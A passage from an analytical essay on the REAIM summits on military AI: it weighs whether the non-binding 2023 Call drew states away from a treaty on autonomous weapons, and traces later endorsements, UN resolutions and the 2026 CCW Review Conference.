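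Sweijs was also scientific adviser to the secretariat of the Global Commission, and so had a professional interest in this kind of norm-building. The low ratings for the Call's main theme suggest that this did not make the paper lenient. Its conclusion is still hopeful, because Sweijs and Romansky think that overlapping initiatives can strengthen one another and that laying foundations first has helped states reach agreement later. They list many past arms agreements but do not trace how a loose declaration led to any of them.

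### Whether a treaty would otherwise have advanced

A treaty would probably not have made more progress within the CCW without the summit, which weakens the charge that the summit distracted governments from binding rules. Docherty and Wareham themselves blame the consensus rule for most of the lack of progress, and report that a handful of military powers, notably Russia, had repeatedly blocked proposals to negotiate since 2021. Russia, India and Israel, none of which endorsed the Call, all opposed the two-tier approach to autonomous weapons, and any of them could have blocked a treaty with or without the summit.

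The United States is a harder case. Dunlap praised the declaration as "an admirable step to preempt attempts to regulate" AI in ways that do not serve American interests, which is close to what the campaigners suspected. Dunlap, an outside commentator, may have misjudged the government's motives. The United States had already opposed a binding agreement for years, so the declaration did not take an American vote away from the treaty.

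The assumption is more plausible outside the CCW. Docherty and Wareham wanted like-minded states to negotiate independently, as they did on landmines and cluster munitions, or through the UN General Assembly, as they did on the ban on nuclear weapons. They wrote that states can agree a strong treaty in 15 months or less if they vote instead of requiring consensus. Such a process needs governments to lead it, and the Netherlands put its diplomatic effort into REAIM. But Dutch ministers were sceptical of negotiating outside the CCW, so they would probably not have led such talks in 2023. They doubted the value of a treaty without the major military powers, and the landmine treaty gives that view some support, since the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

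Neither Stop Killer Robots nor Docherty and Wareham named a government that had backed a treaty and then became less supportive of it after endorsing the Call, which would have been direct evidence of distraction. Chile, for example, backed both the Call and the Communiqué. But both assessments appeared within weeks of the summit, too soon to tell whether governments would gradually come to treat REAIM as a substitute for a treaty.

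## What states' later conduct shows

The 2023 summit raised the most hope when the United States and China endorsed the same text, soon after a Chinese balloon over American territory had set off a diplomatic quarrel between them. Two weeks after the summit, CNAS's *U.S. and China Can Show World Leadership by Safeguarding Military AI* (2023) urged the two governments to "move beyond unilateral statements" and develop confidence-building measures together. It warned that competition could push armed forces to field unsafe systems, much as it had pushed companies to release chatbots too early.

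Reuters reported that China's representative, Jian Tan, told the summit that countries should work through the United Nations. China might therefore have had little interest in the forum even when it accepted the text.

### What the Chinese endorsement was worth

China's endorsement is hard to interpret because of the opt-out rule and the late circulation of the text, which Boulanin reported. A government's presence on the list of endorsers shows only that it did not object. It may have supported the Call, thought it harmless, or not finished reading it.

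China's presence on the Call's list was probably not an oversight, since India, Brazil and South Africa managed to stay off it. But staying on bound China to almost nothing, because the Call contains so little that a government could break, while opting out would have made China look less responsible than the United States. Even a government that wanted no limits on military AI might therefore have stayed on. The listing shows that China did not mind the association, but it is very weak evidence of what China would accept for its own armed forces.

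China's vote at the UN later that year is better evidence, because a delegation has to decide how to vote. On 1 November 2023 the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 164 to 5 for an Austrian-led resolution on autonomous weapons. The resolution only put the subject on the Assembly's agenda and asked the secretary-general for a report. According to Boulanin, the United States, the United Kingdom and France voted for it and China abstained. A preference for UN channels therefore cannot fully explain China's later distance from REAIM.

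The United States and China made some progress of the kind CNAS wanted, but through bilateral meetings between their leaders. AI was a key point when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in November 2023. A year later, the White House said they had agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding in Shenzhen, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Describing it in an interview, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that no major operation should start without a human involved. The second version would not cover most military uses of AI.

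Bessent's account also gives only the American side. As reported, none of these understandings includes an exchange of information or a warning procedure, so they are not yet confidence-building measures. No source traces them to the summit in The Hague.

### Seoul and A Coruña

The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a "Blueprint for Action". According to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), more than 60 countries endorsed it, including the United States but not China. The third summit, in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026, produced "Pathways to Action". A week later, Horowitz and Kahn's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, reported that 35 countries had endorsed it, with neither the United States nor China among them.

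More governments endorsed the declaration after the often-quoted count of 35. RSIS counted 40 endorsers on 26 February, and the undated list in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45, still without the United States or China. Based on that list, the number of endorsers fell by about a quarter between Seoul and A Coruña, a smaller drop than the figure of 35 suggests.

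Comparisons with The Hague are less reliable. The Spanish list kept growing after the summit, which suggests that governments had to sign up to be listed. A sign-up rule usually produces a shorter list than an opt-out rule, even with the same level of support. If South Korea also asked governments to sign up, support may have grown between 2023 and 2024, and China's absence from the Seoul list may partly reflect the new rule.

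Vestner and François-Blouin were concerned in 2023 that mainly Western states were leading on the issue. Of the 45 endorsers on the Spanish list, 28 are European, not counting Turkey, Georgia and Armenia, while four are African and three are Latin American. The list includes Austria, which stayed out in 2023, but not India, Brazil or South Africa, which also declined that year.

The United States and China attended the A Coruña summit, though Horowitz and Kahn report that their delegations were much smaller than in Seoul. Both countries have barely kept the Call's promise to continue the dialogue, which was the only one outsiders could easily check.

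### Why the two powers dropped out

This may be partly because the texts became more demanding. The Blueprint was more specific than the Call and included a passage on keeping human control over the use of nuclear weapons. That passage is unlikely to have been the main reason for China's refusal in Seoul, since Xi agreed to much the same principle with Biden two months later.

The explanation fits the United States less well, since it endorsed the Blueprint, which contains that passage, but did not later endorse the Pathways, which omits it. The Pathways is, however, more demanding than the Call in other respects. RSIS finds five paragraphs in it on national policies to guarantee human responsibility throughout an AI system's life, whereas the Call only invited states to write strategies.

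Rivalry between the two powers was already intense when both endorsed the Call, so it does not by itself explain the change. It also did not stop their leaders from agreeing with each other on similar principles.

The change of administration in Washington fits the American case best, since the United States endorsed the 2023 and 2024 documents under Biden and declined to endorse the 2026 one under Trump. The change can't explain China's refusal in Seoul, which came while Biden was still president. Horowitz and Kahn think the change also affected other countries, because governments unsure of their standing with Washington hesitate to sign principles that the great powers might oppose.

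The Spanish list gives this idea some support. Twenty-two of the 27 EU members endorsed the Pathways. The other five, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia, all rely on American protection through NATO, and all but Slovakia border Russia. But they may have been unwilling to accept limits on weapons they might need against Russia, and Finland, which has the longest border with Russia of any EU country, did endorse.

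RSIS also cites a loss of momentum after the third summit, due in the second half of 2025, slipped to 2026. It rejects the suggestion that a new track at the UN General Assembly drew states away, since REAIM's founders, the Netherlands and South Korea, sponsored the resolutions that created it. That shows they saw the two tracks as complementary. Other governments may still have decided that one forum on military AI was enough and preferred the one where every state has a seat.

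### Whether the summits should continue

Horowitz and Kahn want middle powers, which created REAIM and have hosted every summit, to continue it without waiting for the United States or China. In their view, armed forces mostly want to learn how to use AI safely and effectively, and REAIM connects them with UN diplomats, who tend to focus on restrictions. They think the organisers should keep inviting both countries but not worry about how much they take part. They fear that if middle powers scaled REAIM back, armed forces would keep adopting AI under "a patchwork of haphazard policies" and learn little from one another.

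This is a sensible plan for sharing good practice, but it gives up much of what made the 2023 endorsement seem valuable. Confidence-building measures between Spain and South Korea, for example, would do nothing to stop the United States and China from misreading each other's systems. The plan also depends on countries outside Europe. Horowitz and Kahn want REAIM to help these countries with training and expertise, but few of them have endorsed the latest document.

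RSIS agrees that middle powers could sustain the forum but is less sure that they will. The third summit ended with no sign of a fourth. The summits have produced three outcome documents, and RSIS thinks any further summit should work on putting safeguards into practice, because otherwise states will remain free to pursue military advantage through AI.

RSIS also compared the Pathways with GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of the Global Commission that the Dutch government had announced in The Hague. It found that the Pathways broadly follows the Commission's three guiding principles, which concern international law, structured testing throughout a system's life, and support for people to make informed decisions. But only two of the Commission's five core recommendations are in the text:

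| The Commission's core recommendation | In the Pathways? |
|---|---|
| Base the development and use of military AI on ethical principles and international law | Yes |
| Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility | Yes |
| Conclude a legally binding agreement on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | No |
| Set up a permanent dialogue | No |
| Set up a central network of experts to help states build knowledge and capacity | No |

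The two recommendations that governments took up largely restate what many of them already accepted, and each government can carry them out at home. The other three would have required a treaty or new institutions. RSIS attributes the last two omissions to cost. On the nuclear recommendation, it notes that every nuclear-armed state either voted against a 2025 General Assembly resolution on AI and nuclear weapons or abstained. Three of these states, France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom, endorsed the Pathways, so the nuclear recommendation would have met resistance even without the United States and China.

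The Commission's report also complicates the argument that non-binding processes lead away from binding law. The Commission grew out of the 2023 summit and recommended a binding rule, although on nuclear decisions and not on autonomous weapons. The governments that met in A Coruña left that rule out of their document. The document still opens by recognising that military AI can contribute to peace and security (REAIM, 2026), in much the same tone that campaigners had disliked in The Hague.

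### What reached the United Nations

The US Political Declaration had 49 endorsers within a year of its launch at the summit, though the other governments joined only after Washington revised it. Its later history suggests it depended heavily on American leadership. In February 2026, Horowitz and Kahn described its training and capacity-building work as something done "previously" and proposed that REAIM take over some of it.

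There is better evidence that the summit influenced the UN's agenda. In late 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 on AI in the military domain, sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea. *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Afina and Paoli, 2025) points out that the resolution recognises both the opportunities and the risks. The resolution also called for the UN to examine military AI beyond weapons, which the Netherlands had given as the reason for holding the 2023 summit. UNIDIR's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* links the resolution to growing awareness of the subject, prompted by initiatives outside the UN.

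A second resolution from the same sponsors, 80/58 in 2025, led to three days of informal exchanges in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Writing in Just Security the following month, Vestner and Simon Cleobury thought these could develop into a single permanent forum open to all states. They did not expect this to be easy, because many initiatives already compete and the great powers are reluctant to make norms together. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reports that the UN announced a further initiative in October.

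Other events also contributed. The Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, at Britain's initiative. Boulanin attributes that meeting partly to the release of ChatGPT and to a widely read open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments. Military AI would probably have reached the General Assembly eventually without REAIM, but the shared sponsors and subject matter make it likely that the summit made this happen sooner and gave the debate its broad scope.

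The resolutions commit governments to further discussion, but putting a subject on the agenda does not by itself build a norm. Horowitz and Kahn describe national policies as haphazard three years after the Call invited states to write them, which suggests that few states have changed what their armed forces do.

### What happened to the treaty talks

Support for negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons grew after 2023, which suggests that REAIM did not draw governments away from one. In September 2025 Brazil stated on behalf of 42 states that the draft text in the CCW talks was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later the total was 76 states, 70 of them parties to the convention, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Part of the increase came from a statement by the African Group on behalf of its members. Automated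 Decision Research is the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots, so it has an interest in a high number, but it lists the statements it counts.

Automated Decision Research also counts 130 states that have at some time expressed general support for a binding instrument. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a count from the middle of the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026. The three totals measure different things, and some of the 76 states have never explicitly asked for a binding instrument, so the numbers don't show whether support has risen or fallen.

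The Netherlands, which founded REAIM, chaired the CCW expert group from 2024 and led the drafting of the text that the 76 states endorsed. Treaty supporters wanted to negotiate from that text, so the Dutch role counts against the distraction argument.

The Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, was supposed to decide the next step. Seven countries proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for such rules, describes how the proposal was weakened. At first, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By the early hours of Saturday, the text referred only to negotiating "an instrument", and Russia still objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. The final version asks states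 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and leaves its legal status open.

States agreed to more UN talks on AI killer robots and now have until 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could be viewed positively or negatively. Negotiators told NPR, in *Killer robots* (2026), that it was better than nothing.

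Accounts differ on the American role. Løvold describes the United States and Russia as weakening the text together. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a second-hand summary of the Guardian's reporting, says that diplomats accused Russia of filibustering but thought the Americans were looking for a compromise. In both accounts, the United States still did not want to commit to binding rules. Russia did the most to block the result, but it was not at the 2023 summit, so REAIM can hardly have distracted it.

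According to Bot Mutiny, China expressed support for a new protocol, or at least willingness to accept one. This may be a real change from 2023, when China opposed the chair's definition of autonomous weapons. But Russia was certain to object, so China risked little by sounding open, as it had risked little by staying on the list in The Hague.

Bot Mutiny also names South Korea, Japan, Turkey, the United Kingdom, France and Germany among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. All six endorsed the Pathways, as we would expect if the distraction argument were right. But Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama, four of the seven countries that proposed the negotiations, endorsed it too, so evidently we cannot infer whether a government wants a treaty from its endorsement of a REAIM document. None of the accounts of the conference identifies a government that stopped supporting a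 treaty after joining REAIM.

Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will now have to pursue them outside the CCW, where Russia and the United States would have no veto. Such talks would test the distraction argument better than anything since 2023. REAIM's European supporters would have to decide whether to join a treaty process without the major military powers. Dutch ministers doubted in 2023 that such a process was worth having.
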